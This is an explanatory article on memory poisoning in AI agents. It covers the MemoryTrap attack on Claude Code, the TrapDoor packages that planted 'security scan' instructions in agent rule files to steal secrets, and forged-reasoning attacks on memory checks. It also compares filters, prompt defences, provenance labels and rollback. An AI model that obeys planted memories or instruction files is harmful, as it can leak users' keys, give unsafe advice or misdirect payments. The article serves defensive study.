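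The number of attempts could be much higher than 50. Microsoft looked at links in emails, so it would have missed a button that appeared only on a website, unless someone had emailed the link. It also gives customers a query that searches links to AI assistants for words such as "remember", "trusted" and "future". If its own researchers searched in a similar way, they would have missed requests with different wording, which would help explain why every request they found contained a phrase like these.

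Companies can pursue the same aim without memory by placing text on pages that AI search tools read. Search Engine Journal's *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard* describes a Cornell Tech preprint in which researchers tested three open-source research agents in a simulation. About 13 words planted in a comment on a frequently retrieved page got a chosen name into 38 to 51 per cent of the reports from sessions that retrieved the page. Google's spam rules now forbid trying to manipulate AI answers in its search engine. Deleting the planted comment keeps it out of later reports, but a memory saved through a summary button stays in the user's account even after the company has removed the button from its site.

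### Files that coding agents trust

By April 2026, Cisco had disclosed an attack on the memory of Claude Code. In the demonstration, a user asks the agent to set up a software project downloaded from the internet. Claude Code offers to install the additional packages the project needs, and the user agrees. One package contains a program that runs automatically during installation, a common feature that criminals have long abused.

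The program overwrites the memory files of every project on the computer. In the version Cisco tested, Claude Code loaded the first 200 lines of these files into its system prompt, where the model gives text particular weight. The program also changes a global settings file to add more of the attacker's text to the context window before every request, and turns the memory feature back on if the user has disabled it.

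Cisco's researchers first planted a harmless instruction to begin every answer with a certain phrase, and Claude Code followed it each time. They then planted false security advice. When they asked where to keep an API key, which works like a password for an online service, the agent recommended writing it directly into the project's source code and offered to set up the files. It didn't warn that anyone with access to the code could read the key.

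Anthropic stopped putting user memories in Claude Code's system prompt in version 2.1.50. A Cisco researcher considers this the right fix for the attack path they found, and calls the attack MemoryTrap in OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*. Anthropic told Cisco that it treats a computer's user and any program running under that user's account as fully trusted, and that users are responsible for checking what they install.

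Anthropic has a point, because a program that can overwrite these files can usually also read the user's passwords. The demonstration didn't have to persuade a model to save anything, so it doesn't show how easily Claude Code accepts false memories from a web page. But a developer who removes the package and changes every password may still have an agent that recommends unsafe code.

Cisco's Idan Habler warned in a Help Net Security interview, *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users*, that a single poisoned memory could spread to other users and to agents working in the background. Cisco's own account describes a narrower effect, on all of one user's projects.

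A month later, criminals were using similar files. The Hacker News (2026), drawing on research by the security company Socket, describes a campaign called TrapDoor, with its earliest known activity on 22 May. The attackers published 34 malicious packages, in more than 384 versions, on three public registries where programmers download code. The packages were disguised as useful tools, mostly for developers working with cryptocurrency or AI, and stole passwords, access keys and digital wallets.

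Some of them also planted hidden instructions in CLAUDE.md and in .cursorrules, the equivalent file for the Cursor editor. These instructions asked the coding agent to run a "security scan" that searched for secrets and sent them to the attackers. The attackers also tried to get such files into well-known AI projects, including LangChain and Langflow, by submitting them as ordinary contributions. If a project had accepted one, the agent of anyone who downloaded the project might have read the instructions, even if that person had never installed a malicious package.

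In TrapDoor, criminals tried to use agents' instruction files. The agents hadn't written these files from experience, but they load them in every session, so a planted line can persist much as a memory does. The Hacker News doesn't report that any project accepted the contributions or that any agent ran the fake scan. Socket thinks the attackers were probably testing whether the method would work. The packages could steal secrets by themselves, so investigators couldn't tell from a victim's losses whether the instructions to the agent had contributed.

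### How widely do attackers use it?

In *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (O'Flaherty, November 2026), David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the IT company Conscia, said that attackers weren't yet using memory poisoning broadly and that most known examples came from researchers. His claims and Microsoft's report of 31 companies are based on evidence about different people and different stages of an attack, so they don't necessarily conflict.

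| Case | Who did it | Did the content reach memory? | Was there a later effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 2024 | Researcher | Yes | Yes, the app sent conversations to his server |
| Gemini, 2025 | Researcher | Yes | Gemini kept false facts about the user |
| Bedrock, 2025 | Researchers | Yes | Yes, the chatbot sent out booking details |
| Summary buttons, 2026 | Businesses | Yes in Microsoft's illustration, unknown for real users | Unknown |
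| Claude Code, 2026 | Researchers | Yes, through an installed program | Yes, the agent gave unsafe advice |
| TrapDoor, 2026 | Criminals | Packages could write to instruction files, outcome for contributions unknown | Unknown |

The researchers could show the whole attack because they also played the victim. When somebody used the technique on strangers, the public record shows the attempt but little or nothing of what followed. Press coverage can make a researcher's demonstration look like an attack on real users. In August 2026, for instance, IT Pro's *Trust your AI agents?* reported a warning from the security company Forcepoint that hidden text on web pages could plant fake suppliers in an agent's memory. The example was a travel assistant in Forcepoint's own proof of concept. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts*, which covered the same research,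 lists ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Microsoft 365 Copilot as products on which people have demonstrated the technique. Those demonstrations are not evidence that anyone has attacked the products' customers.

Kasabji was speaking about attackers, and Microsoft stresses that the companies it found weren't hackers. The two groups also have different incentives. A marketing department can add a button to its site at almost no cost and loses little if most assistants ignore the request. A thief who has already got a program onto someone's computer can take the passwords that day, so he has less reason to wait weeks for an agent to retrieve a memory. One criminal campaign is also consistent with the claim that broad use hasn't begun.

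Both claims could still be wrong about the scale, because planting a memory leaves few signs at the time. Someone who gets a biased recommendation has no reason to report it and may never connect it with a button they clicked a month earlier. Kasabji himself notes that an agent may act on a planted memory weeks later, in a conversation that doesn't involve the attacker.

A delay also makes investigators undercount planted memories when the practice is spreading. If the number of planted memories doubles every month and each takes three months to have an effect, the effects investigators see this month come from memories planted three months ago, when there were an eighth as many. The original entries may also be gone by then. One AgentCore configuration that Unit 42 shows keeps memories for 30 days, so an investigator who arrives after three months may find only later notes that repeat the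 false information.

Attempts are easier to count than successes, but counting them can exaggerate the problem, since some of Microsoft's 50 requests may never have produced a memory. The companies that run the assistants could measure successes by searching saved memories for the wording of known requests, then asking the assistant the same questions with and without each matching memory and comparing its recommendations. Microsoft's post includes no such figures for Copilot.

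## Can harmful content be recognised before it is stored?

In most of the attacks described so far, the attacker's text passes through the agent's software before it becomes a memory, so a check at that point could keep it out. The check might look for hidden commands, compare the text with what the agent already remembers, or ask the user. Checks that judge content work fairly well when the text looks like an attack, but text that is merely false contains much less evidence for them to detect.

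### Filters for hidden commands

Dash and colleagues ran four existing prompt-injection filters on attacks from MPBench. PIGuard and CommandSans are small classifiers, and DataFilter is a language model with 8 billion parameters trained for this task. PromptArmor uses a large general-purpose model, here Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, to look for injected instructions. The researchers also retrained or adapted three of the filters for memory attacks.

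The table gives the results in per cent. The last column, calculated from the published rates, is the share of alarms that would be correct if one in 1,000 incoming items carried an attack.

| Filter | Attacks caught | Strong-signal | Weak-signal | False alarms | Correct alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 38.33 | 51.67 | 18.34 | 0.33 | 10 |
| PIGuard, retrained | 47.67 | 48.33 | 46.66 | 5.33 | 0.9 |
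| DataFilter | 23.00 | 28.86 | 10.74 | 53.33 | 0.04 |
| CommandSans | 52.33 | 68.33 | 28.34 | 45.00 | 0.1 |
| CommandSans, retrained | 61.00 | 72.78 | 43.33 | 8.67 | 0.7 |
| PromptArmor | 67.67 | 84.44 | 42.50 | 1.00 | 6 |
| PromptArmor, adapted | 61.60 | 74.45 | 42.34 | 2.67 | 2 |

PromptArmor best balanced catching attacks against avoiding false alarms, but it missed more than half of the weak-signal attacks, which contain no command. DataFilter flagged harmless text more than twice as often as attacks, so an item it flagged was less likely to be an attack than one it let through. Retraining clearly helped only CommandSans, mainly by reducing its false alarms, which remained frequent. Adapting PromptArmor made it miss more attacks and raise more false alarms.

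Dash and colleagues conclude that the weakness is structural. The network guide that tells staff where to re-enter their passwords may read the same whether the company or a thief owns the address, so a filter that has only the text cannot tell the two apart. Further training can make the filter more likely to flag any sentence about passwords, so it catches more false ones but also blocks more true ones. Retraining PIGuard had roughly this effect, raising its detection of weak-signal attacks from 18 to 47 per cent and its false alarms sixteenfold. To do better, a check needs information from outside the text, such as a list of the company's own addresses.

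Torres and colleagues found an even wider gap with their GhostWriter emails. PromptArmor, this time running on GPT-5.4-mini, caught 85 per cent of the emails that gave the agent instructions. It caught only 6 per cent of those that attempted the same attack by politely stating a false fact, for instance that a new colleague now handles records and should receive copies of proposals. DataFilter caught no emails of either kind.

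### What an alarm is worth

PromptArmor's false alarm rate of 1 per cent sounds low, but harmless items vastly outnumber attacks. Suppose 100,000 items arrive and 100 of them carry an attack. The filter catches about 68 of the 100 and also flags 1 per cent of the 99,900 harmless items, which is 999. Only 68 of its 1,067 alarms are correct, or about 6 per cent. In general,

share of correct alarms = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

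where p is the share of items that carry an attack, d the share of attacks the filter catches, and f its false alarm rate.

The figure of one in 1,000 is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. At one in 100, about 41 per cent of alarms would be correct. The false alarm rate is also uncertain. Most of the published percentages are consistent with samples of about 300 items, in which a rate of 1 per cent would mean three false alarms. Three in 300 is compatible with a true rate between about 0.2 and 2.9 per cent. If one in 1,000 is right, the share of correct alarms would be about 25 per cent at the lower rate and about 2 per cent at the higher one.

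An alarm that is right 6 per cent of the time is still informative, because an item that triggers it is more than sixty times as likely to be an attack as the average item. Whether the alarm is useful depends on what the software does next. If the software leaves the item out of memory, the user loses one harmless item in 100 and can tell the agent again if it mattered. Asking the user each time demands more of their attention. Someone whose assistant reads 100 items a day would face about one question a day, and only about one a fortnight would concern a real attack. About once a month, another attack would get past the filter without any question. After two weeks of correctly clicking "save", a person may well click it again when the item is an attack. Dash and colleagues didn't test how people respond to such questions.

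Users can also judge some memories better than others. They know whether they prefer a certain brand of cola, but often can't tell whether a password address is genuine, so confirmation works better for facts about the user than for facts about the world. The form of the question matters too, since MPBench's conditional commands exploited a "yes" that the user had given to something else. A safer design would show the user the exact entry and its source, and have the software rather than the model link the answer to that entry.

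### Firmer prompts and marked text

An operator can also leave the text unchanged and tell the model not to save what it finds there. Pulipaka and colleagues tested this on assistants that control their own memory tool. Their simplest defence adds a fixed warning to the end of the system prompt. The warning tells the model to treat instructions in documents as data, and to update memory in response to outside content only if the user confirms it.

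A more elaborate version revises the wording automatically, using a method called GEPA. A model reads records of the current wording's failures and proposes a revision, and GEPA keeps the versions that work best. The final wording is almost 2,000 characters long. Its central rule is that the assistant may save something only if the user asks for it in a request they typed themselves.

The researchers also tried marking, often called spotlighting, which labels the start and end of a document and adds a reminder that the content between the labels is untrusted. Their last defence combined marking with the fixed warning.

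The researchers tested each defence against the original attack template and an adapted one, which they produced by running the same automated search against the defended prompts. The table shows the write rate (%) for planted tastes and beliefs, with the original attack before the arrow and the adapted one after it.

| Model | No defence | Fixed warning | Optimised prompt | Marking | Warning and marking |
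|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4 | 96.8 → 93.2 | 0.0 → 2.6 | 69.6 → 84.0 | 16.0 → 26.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8 | 94.6 → 90.4 | 1.2 → 15.2 | 4.6 → 4.8 | 1.8 → 2.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2 | 21.0 → 6.6 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.2 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 95.0 | 86.6 → 98.8 | 6.2 → 64.6 | 4.8 → 3.2 | 3.4 → 3.0 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2 | 89.4 → 96.6 | 0.4 → 25.2 | 78.8 → 67.4 | 68.2 → 56.4 |

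With the optimised prompt, the write rate stayed at zero for Claude and Gemini. On Kimi, it rose from 6.2 to 64.6 per cent once the attacker adapted, and the rate for planted actions rose from 2.5 to 37.5 per cent. The researchers had developed the wording partly on Kimi-K2.5, the model's predecessor, but that didn't protect the newer model. Signs of this weakness had appeared during development, when wording that handled about 22 of 24 test cases got only 6 of 24 right on a new set with a stronger attack.

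No defence was best for every model. Marking worked well on Kimi and GPT-5.5 but barely on GPT-5.4 or DeepSeek, where the optimised prompt did much better. An operator who changes models therefore has to test the defence again, even when both models come from the same company. The study didn't test the two defences together, which would be an obvious next step because each covers cases in which the other fails.

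The adapted attack sometimes did worse than the original, for example on Claude with the fixed warning, so the search evidently doesn't always find the strongest attack. The zeros therefore show only that two particular templates failed.

To test whether the two prompt defences interfered with normal use, Pulipaka and colleagues gave each model 70 direct requests to remember something. The models saved something in at least 98.6 per cent of cases, and 95.1 per cent of all requests produced an entry with the right content. But these requests came without a document. Many agents also save useful details they find while working, such as the closing time of a hotel's reception desk, and the optimised prompt forbids this unless the user asks. In effect, the prompt restricts memories by their origin, and software could enforce that restriction without relying on the model.

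### Scanning documents and reading activations

A separate model can also read each document before the assistant does. Pulipaka and colleagues had five open-weight models search documents for injected instructions and report where the injection began and ended, so that software could remove only that text. The best scanner, Gemma-4-26B, flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the attacks and located at least 95.5 per cent. The smallest, Gemma-4-E2B, flagged between 67.5 and 85.5 per cent, depending on the set of documents, and located fewer than half. None of the five flagged a harmless document.

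These results are far better than those of MPBench's filters, but the task was easier because the attacks came from twenty fixed templates, such as commands hidden in comments and requests to ignore earlier instructions, and no attacker adapted them to the scanner. A false fact in an otherwise ordinary network guide has no clear beginning or end for the scanner to report.

A probe is a simple classifier that works on the numbers a model computes internally as it processes a document, rather than on the text itself. The researchers trained probes for six open-weight models, using 125 documents with and without planted instructions. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen document with an attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The best kind of single-layer probe reached between 0.93 and 0.99, and the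 attack's position in the document hardly mattered. People who use a commercial model over the internet usually can't run a probe, because the provider doesn't expose these internal numbers.

A high AUROC can also make a probe seem more reliable than it is. If the scores for attacks and harmless items follow bell curves of equal width, a probe with an AUROC of 0.95 catches only half of the attacks at a false alarm rate of 1 per cent. If one item in 1,000 is an attack, about 5 per cent of the probe's alarms would be correct.

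The probes also seem to detect that a document contains an injection, whether or not the injection works. A probe on GPT-OSS-20B reached 0.98 even though the model never stored the planted memory. That is enough for a warning, but the harmless documents in the test had nothing planted in them, so it is unclear whether a probe would also flag a colleague's genuine request to remember something. Neither the probes nor the scanner was tested against attacks designed to get past them.

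### Scoring each memory

Torres and colleagues built a defence, AM-Sentry, that judges each proposed memory and not the whole document. It has three levels of strictness. At the lowest, a language model decides only whether the entry is likely to be useful later. At the middle level, the model gives scores between 0 and 1 that go into two formulas:

usefulness = 0.6 × utility + 0.4 × trust

vulnerability = type × (1 − origin)

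The software saves an entry if its usefulness score is above 0.4 and its vulnerability score is below 0.6. An instruction scores 1 for type, contact information scores 0.1 and a plain fact scores 0. An entry from the user scores 1 for origin, and one from an untrusted email scores 0.2.

An instruction in an untrusted email therefore has a vulnerability of 1 × 0.8 = 0.8, and the software rejects it. A claim in the same email that a colleague has a new address scores 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 and passes easily, and a plain fact scores zero wherever it comes from. The usefulness test is unlikely to stop the new address either, because an entry that the model rates as essential gets 0.6 even with no trust. So the formulas, like the command filters, can miss false claims that contain no instruction. This fits the results for the emails that described false facts. With GPT-5.4-mini or Gemini-2.5-Flash as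 the judge, the middle level still let at least 70 per cent of them into memory.

The strictest level uses a model to judge whether an entry could change the agent's behaviour, for example by redirecting messages, and rejects the entry if the risk is too high. The model also scores six other points. Contradicting existing memories counts for only a tenth of the final score, which leaves room for genuine changes such as a new deadline. A second model then looks for signs that the attacker's text has manipulated the first. This level admitted 15 per cent of the planted memories on average with GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but 77 per cent with Llama 3.1 8B.

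The choice of judge also mattered in a study by Pulipaka and colleagues, in which five small models each served as the external memory manager for the same conversations. Their write rates ranged from 24 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 64 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

AM-Sentry can screen memories again when the agent retrieves them, dropping any that contain directives or are unrelated to the request. With the strictest level and this screen together, fewer than 12 per cent of attacks changed the agent's behaviour on average, or 20 per cent with Llama. Without a defence, about 60 per cent did.

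To measure the loss of usefulness, the researchers gave the agents 32 emails and calendar events from a simulated working week, followed by questions and tasks, some about plans that had changed. With A-MEM, the strictest level or the screen typically lowered the score for matching the reference answer by 0.01 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, and made the agents' choice of tools only slightly worse. The losses were larger with Llama because it also blocked many legitimate memories. ExpeL, an agent that stores past sequences of actions, generally performed worse as the rules became stricter.

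That is a small drawback, but 32 events are too few to show whether an agent would lose something it needs only once in several months. Torres and colleagues chose the weights in the formulas by intuition. They also tested only attackers who didn't know about the defence, and Kimi's results with the optimised prompt show how much that can matter.

### When agreement is evidence

Another kind of check looks for memories that don't fit with the others. *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) describes A-MemGuard, which does this when the agent retrieves memories. The model works out separately what each retrieved memory would lead it to do. The software discards memories that would lead to a different action from the rest and records the failure as a lesson for later.

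A-MemGuard's check needs several memories that bear on the same decision. The benchmark *MemForm* (2026) uses an adapted version that skips the check when there is only one record, because the check is undefined in that case. Torres et al. consider the method inapplicable to memories that hold facts, such as a colleague's address, because these include no reasoning to compare. Reports of its effectiveness are also hard to interpret. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) reports that it stops more than 95 per cent of attacks and slows the system by about 15 per cent, but describes a check that happens before storage.

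*Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that defeated A-MemGuard by forging the agreement between memories that it relies on. An attacker with write access to the memory store adds forged notes to an agent's record of its own past decisions. In a hospital, for example, the notes state that another system has already checked the incoming patient data. Further notes cite the earlier ones and describe the practice as well established. Once the forgeries outnumber the genuine records among those retrieved, the genuine ones become the outliers. Without a defence, the attack succeeded in up to 100 per cent of trials.

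The forged notes agree with each other because one person wrote them all. Suppose a colleague's supposed new address is as likely to be false as true at the outset, and a report of such a change is nine times as likely if the change is real. Then

odds that it is true = 9ᵏ

where k is the number of independent reports. One email gives odds of 9 to 1, or 90 per cent. If the staff directory and a phone call to the colleague also confirm the address, the odds are 729 to 1. But if the agent saves the email, then a summary of it, then a note that it has written to the new address, memory holds three entries that agree and k is still 1.

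A check that compares only the content of the entries can't determine k. *MemLineage* (2026) similarly notes that when an agent summarises planted text, the summary is genuine and in the agent's own words, and only a record of its origin would distinguish it from a harmless one. Different senders don't prove independence either, because one attacker can write from several addresses.

Majorities also favour old information. If the colleague really has moved, ten entries with the old address will outvote the one that is correct.

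Karamchandani and colleagues propose a defence, SENTINEL, which checks each entry for features typical of forged reasoning before it enters memory. It uses fixed rules instead of a language model and takes less than a millisecond per entry. In the best case it reduced the attack's success to zero, and it raised no false alarms on 326 genuine entries. That sample is too small to rule out a false alarm rate of almost 1 per cent, and the researchers left the question of attackers who know all the rules to future work. Some honest records may also resemble forgeries, such as an agent's accurate note that it has checked the same kind of file fifteen times.

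## What can limit the harm once bad information is stored?

Suppose a company's assistant reads a thief's email saying that a supplier has changed banks. The email sounds routine and contains no command, so it passes a filter that checks content before storage, and the assistant saves the claim. When the supplier sends an invoice five weeks later, the company can still avoid paying the thief if its software limits what a claim from an email may influence. The software can apply that limit without knowing whether the claim is true.

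### A memory is only as good as its worst source

The software first needs provenance. It gives every incoming item a label for how much the company trusts the source. The label might be 2 for the user and the company's own records, 1 for approved outside services, and 0 for anything else, including emails from outside. When the agent derives a memory m from several items, the software sets

label(m) = min(labels of sources)

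Each action also has a minimum label, and a memory may influence the action only if the memory's label is at least that high. Answering a question might require a label of 0, booking a meeting room a label of 1, and choosing the account for a payment a label of 2.

The idea goes back to a model of computer security that Kenneth Biba developed in 1977. It sorts data, users and programs into ordered levels of integrity. Users and programs may not corrupt data above their own level or be corrupted by data below it. The strict version forbids programs from reading lower-level data, which would stop an assistant from opening most email. A variant called the low-water mark lets a program read the data but lowers the program's level to match, much as the formula does for memories.

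The assistant's summary of 3 March draws on the user's request (2), an old invoice from the accounts system (2) and the email (0), so its label is min(2, 2, 0) = 0. In April the user asks the assistant to pay the new invoice. The assistant retrieves the summary and proposes a transfer to the new account. Choosing an account requires a label of 2, so the software either blocks the transfer or asks the user to confirm it. A good confirmation request shows the account number and the email it came from, so the user can call the supplier on a number the company already had. If the change is genuine, the check has taken only a phone call. The assistant can still use the summary to answer a question about what the supplier wrote.

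*MemLineage*, a system that signs each memory and records which earlier entries influenced it, applies such rules to individual parts of an action. The recipient of a payment can come from a trusted bill or a new request from the user, but not from an outside note. If trusted records contain another account number, the system can substitute it and retry. In a test of 13 simulated actions that mixed trusted and untrusted material, this approach allowed nine to be completed and kept the attacker's values out of all 13. None were completed under a simpler rule that blocked any action with untrusted material in its context.

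### How a label gets lost

The rule fails if the label disappears when the agent writes the summary. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how a model summarising a session can remove both the suspicious wording of an attack and the fact that the text came from outside. "The supplier's new account is…" then looks like company knowledge, although it began as a stranger's claim. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (2026) offers a test for this, which compares two sessions containing the same claim, one where the finance director made it and one where an unknown sender did. If the resulting memories are interchangeable, the software can't distinguish the two sources when deciding what the claim may authorise.

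Agents can store bad information even without an attacker. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) cites work in which models recorded permissions that nobody had given, even in harmless sessions. Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents*, describe a test in which stored notes sometimes made a user's claim sound more certain than the user had.

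The model that writes the summary is therefore a poor choice for assigning the label. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) proposes that separate software assign the label based only on the channel through which the data arrived, such as the user's authenticated login or an approved tool. In Louck's formal model, an attacker can get around any check that relies on an entry's content or on ancestry inferred from that content, but a check based on the arrival channel held in all 3,270 reachable states. The proof covers a simplified system, and a real one would still have to identify every channel correctly. The label also identifies a claim's source, not whether the claim is true, so false claims from a thief who took over the finance director's account would carry the director's label.

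### When almost everything becomes untrusted

Strict labels, by contrast, soon spread so widely that the agent can do little without asking. If one source in ten is untrusted, a summary of four randomly chosen sources has a 34 per cent chance (1 − 0.9⁴) of including at least one. For a summary of 20 sources, the chance is 88 per cent. A summary that includes an untrusted source gets the low label, and so does every memory derived from it. In early secrecy systems, the secret label spread in a similar way, and a dictionary became secret because somebody had consulted it while writing a secret report.

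According to *AgentKernel* (2026), giving everything from a session the trust label of its least trusted content is safe but impractical for an agent that people work with interactively. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) likewise warns that treating all derived content as untrusted could prevent much of an agent's useful work. The alternative *AgentKernel* describes is to label each memory by the passages that support it. This is much more usable, but an attacker who blurs the boundaries between passages may get a memory labelled as more trustworthy than it should be.

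*MemLineage* can ignore sources that had little influence on a memory. An optional judge, itself a language model, gives each source a weight w between 0 and 1, and the rule becomes

label(m) = min(labels of sources with w > τ)

where τ is a threshold the operator chooses. The weakness appears when the agent summarises a summary. If the weight is 0.9 at the first step and falls by 30 per cent at each further step, it goes from 0.9 to 0.63, 0.44, 0.31 and 0.22. With a threshold of 0.3, the fifth memory in the chain no longer carries the untrusted label. *MemLineage* by default then treats the memory as trusted, as it does any memory without a sufficiently influential source. An attacker can exploit the same default by burying a claim among trusted material. A stricter setting refuses sensitive actions based on memories with no recorded source, but it also blocked a legitimate instruction that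 the user had saved directly.

### Two systems that track origin across sessions

Most of *MemLineage*'s tests used scripted attacks and no live model, so they show that the mechanism works as designed but not how often it would matter. In a small live test, a model summarised an outside document in one session and used the summary in the next. With GPT-5.3-Codex, the document led to an unauthorised action in 5 of 20 trials without a defence and in none of 20 with *MemLineage*. Zero out of 20 is compatible with a true rate of up to 16 per cent. GPT-5.2 never attempted the action, so its trials provided no evidence about the defence.

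A further test used six banking cases and an agent that the researchers had deliberately made easy to fool. The attack succeeded in all six cases without a defence and in none with *MemLineage*. Substituting trusted values also raised completed tasks from two to four. But the trusted bill details came from the benchmark's answer key, whereas a company would have to obtain them from its bank or a supplier register. The labels add less than a millisecond per operation.

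*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents NeuroTaint, which looks for a source's influence on an agent after the agent has acted. It reads the complete log of the agent's work and tracks the source of stored content across sessions. If an action contains no trace of the source's wording, NeuroTaint replaces the source with neutral text and checks whether the agent would still have acted. In 400 scenarios, it found 93.5 per cent of the flows from an outside source to a sensitive action, and 92.1 per cent of the flows it reported were real. Its combined score for these two measures was 0.928, compared with 0.522 for FIDES, an earlier label-tracking design that loses its labels between sessions. However, Cai and colleagues built the benchmark themselves, around the kinds of influence that NeuroTaint looks for. The company could use this kind of audit to find out which email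 had led to a bad transfer, but not to prevent that transfer.

### Letting a claim become trusted

Suppliers sometimes change banks, so the company needs a way to raise a label. It could keep outside claims and its own records in two separate stores, and let the payment tool read only the records. A claim would move into the records only after a check.

Under the rules in *PerMIT* (2026), summaries and tool results stay untrusted by default, however reputable the tool. An entry becomes trusted when enough people with verified identities endorse it, and repeating the claim doesn't add endorsements. If four endorsements are required, an attacker who controls three identities still needs at least one honest person to endorse the entry by mistake. Honest people are more likely to make that mistake if they have all read the same convincing email, so Louck's rule requires a set number of trusted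 parties who are independent of each other.

A user can also approve a single action without raising the label. *PerMIT* limits each confirmation to one exact value and one tool, so approving a transfer to the new account doesn't let the assistant put that account number in a letter to customers. Louck's check requires new approval for each consequential action.

In a long session, an agent can still act on an approval the user has since changed. The user might write "pay it" and then "wait until I've rung them", and a summary of the session might keep only the first message. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* proposes a check that requires the user's complete messages in their original order and blocks the action if any are missing, repeated or out of place.

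### CaMeL and the stored fact

CaMeL (2025), a design by Debenedetti and colleagues, keeps untrusted text away from the model that plans the work. That model sees only the user's request and turns it into a short program, such as one that finds a supplier's latest invoice, reads the account number and pays the amount. A second model with no tools reads the untrusted documents and returns the values the program needs. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and checks the operator's rules before every tool call. An email telling the assistant to forward all invoices to a stranger can't add that step, because the planning model never reads the email.

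A false account number can send money to a thief even when the program follows exactly the steps the user asked for, unless a rule forbids paying accounts named in emails. CaMeL therefore protects against a false stored fact by tracking where the value came from, and this works only as long as the memory keeps the label recording that origin. Louck tested a design of this type that treated everything retrieved from memory as trusted, and it failed. *PerMIT* points out that this result applies to the configuration Louck tested, and not necessarily to every deployment of CaMeL or FIDES.

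The separation would also fail if the software put stored memories into the planning model's prompt, as HERMES does with its own model. The planner would then read the stranger's text a few weeks after it arrived.

### Narrowing what a memory can reach

Giving each user a separate memory stops one person's entries from reaching another. In MemLeak, a study by Lin and colleagues with synthetic users, a shared memory returned other people's entries. Splitting the store, filtering entries by owner, and checking ownership after retrieval each prevented this. The study was about leaks of private information, but the same separation would have stopped MINJA, where an attacker planted records in a memory shared with other users.

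An operator can also separate memories by task, so that notes from reading email never reach the agent that makes payments. This limits the damage from a single bad entry, but the user may have to tell several agents the same thing. Separation also can't help when a single job involves both reading an email and paying an invoice.

Another restriction is to store facts from outside but not standing instructions. Dash and colleagues give a good reason for this, since stored procedures directly govern what an agent does. The restriction would keep out a planted instruction to copy every invoice to a certain address, but not the supplier's new bank account, which would be stored as a fact. In tests by Xie and colleagues, false facts changed later behaviour about twice as often as planted changes to the agent's actions did. A ban on outside instructions therefore also needs labels that limit how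 the agent may use stored facts.

Expiry can work like the labels, with a derived memory expiring no later than whichever of its sources expires first, so that copying a claim doesn't delay its expiry. If the email's claim and every summary of it expire after 30 days, on 2 April, they will be gone eight days before the invoice arrives. Expiry would not have helped if the invoice had come in March. Lin and colleagues warn against the common practice of keeping the memories an agent uses most, because it may preserve planted entries and discard legitimate ones.

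### Rolling back and removing

If the company learns on 14 April that the email was a fraud, it can restore the memory as it stood on 2 March. This removes the claim and everything the assistant built on it, but it also erases six weeks of good notes and can't reverse a payment that has already left the bank. A plain restoration would also bring back anything users had deleted since 2 March, so Lin and colleagues require the software to reapply later deletions and changes in access. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) describes Kumiho, which keeps every version of a memory and marks which one is current, so an investigator can see how a claim changed.

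A more precise repair is to delete the email's claim along with everything derived from it. *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* (2026) found that deleting only the original record left its content about as recoverable from the summaries as deleting nothing did. Rewriting the summary without the record, deleting the summary, or replacing it with a marker each reduced the recoverable content to zero on both models tested.

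Copies are harder to deal with once the agent has learned from them. Lin and colleagues cite a study of skills in which removing the harmful originals recovered little of the lost performance. Removing all their descendants as well recovered more, but not all of it.

Ameur and colleagues (2026), in *Forget the Lineage*, build the removal into encryption. Each memory has a key, and the software computes the key of a derived memory from the keys of its sources. Once the software destroys a source's key, nobody can read the memories derived from it, even in last night's backup. The drawback is that many useful memories disappear too. If the company deletes a random share p of all messages, a memory that draws on f messages survives with a probability of about

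(1 − p)ᶠ

If the company deletes 1 per cent of the messages, a memory based on four messages has a 96 per cent chance of surviving. But if an agent summarises whole sessions and rereads its earlier summaries each time, a memory can draw on more than a hundred messages. In that case, deleting 1 per cent of the messages erased 74.8 per cent of the derived memories.

Lin and colleagues report that, in the same system, an agent that wrote memories from four messages at a time lost only 3.8 per cent. Its score on questions about the conversations fell from 31.8 to 30.7, while the score of an agent that summarised whole sessions fell from 27.8 to 13.8. The agent can write some of the lost memories again from the messages that remain. Smaller summaries also help with labels, because a memory with few sources is less likely to include an untrusted one.

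All these repairs depend on finding the entry. In a memory file, the claim is text that software can locate, delete and search for afterwards. Training adjusts many weights slightly for each example, and later examples adjust the same weights again, so no single part of the model holds the supplier's account number. The surest remedy is to go back to a version of the model from before the email and repeat the later training without it. Developers can also train a model to stop giving an answer, but they then have to check the result by asking questions, and they may miss a wording that still produces the answer.

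Deletion can also fail when the original source is still available. If the email is still in the inbox, the assistant may read it again and save the same claim.

### A second memory that watches for danger

Labels follow individual pieces of information, but some attacks consist of steps that are each permitted. *Safeguarding LLM Agents against Long-Horizon Threats via Shadow Memory* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) addresses these attacks with ShadowMem. A small separate model keeps notes, apart from the agent's own working memory, on the user's intention, suspicious events and known attack patterns. Before each action, the same model reads the notes and approves or rejects the action. In one example, an agent finds a confidential strategy document, looks up an outside contact and prepares to email him the document. ShadowMem allows the two searches and blocks the email.

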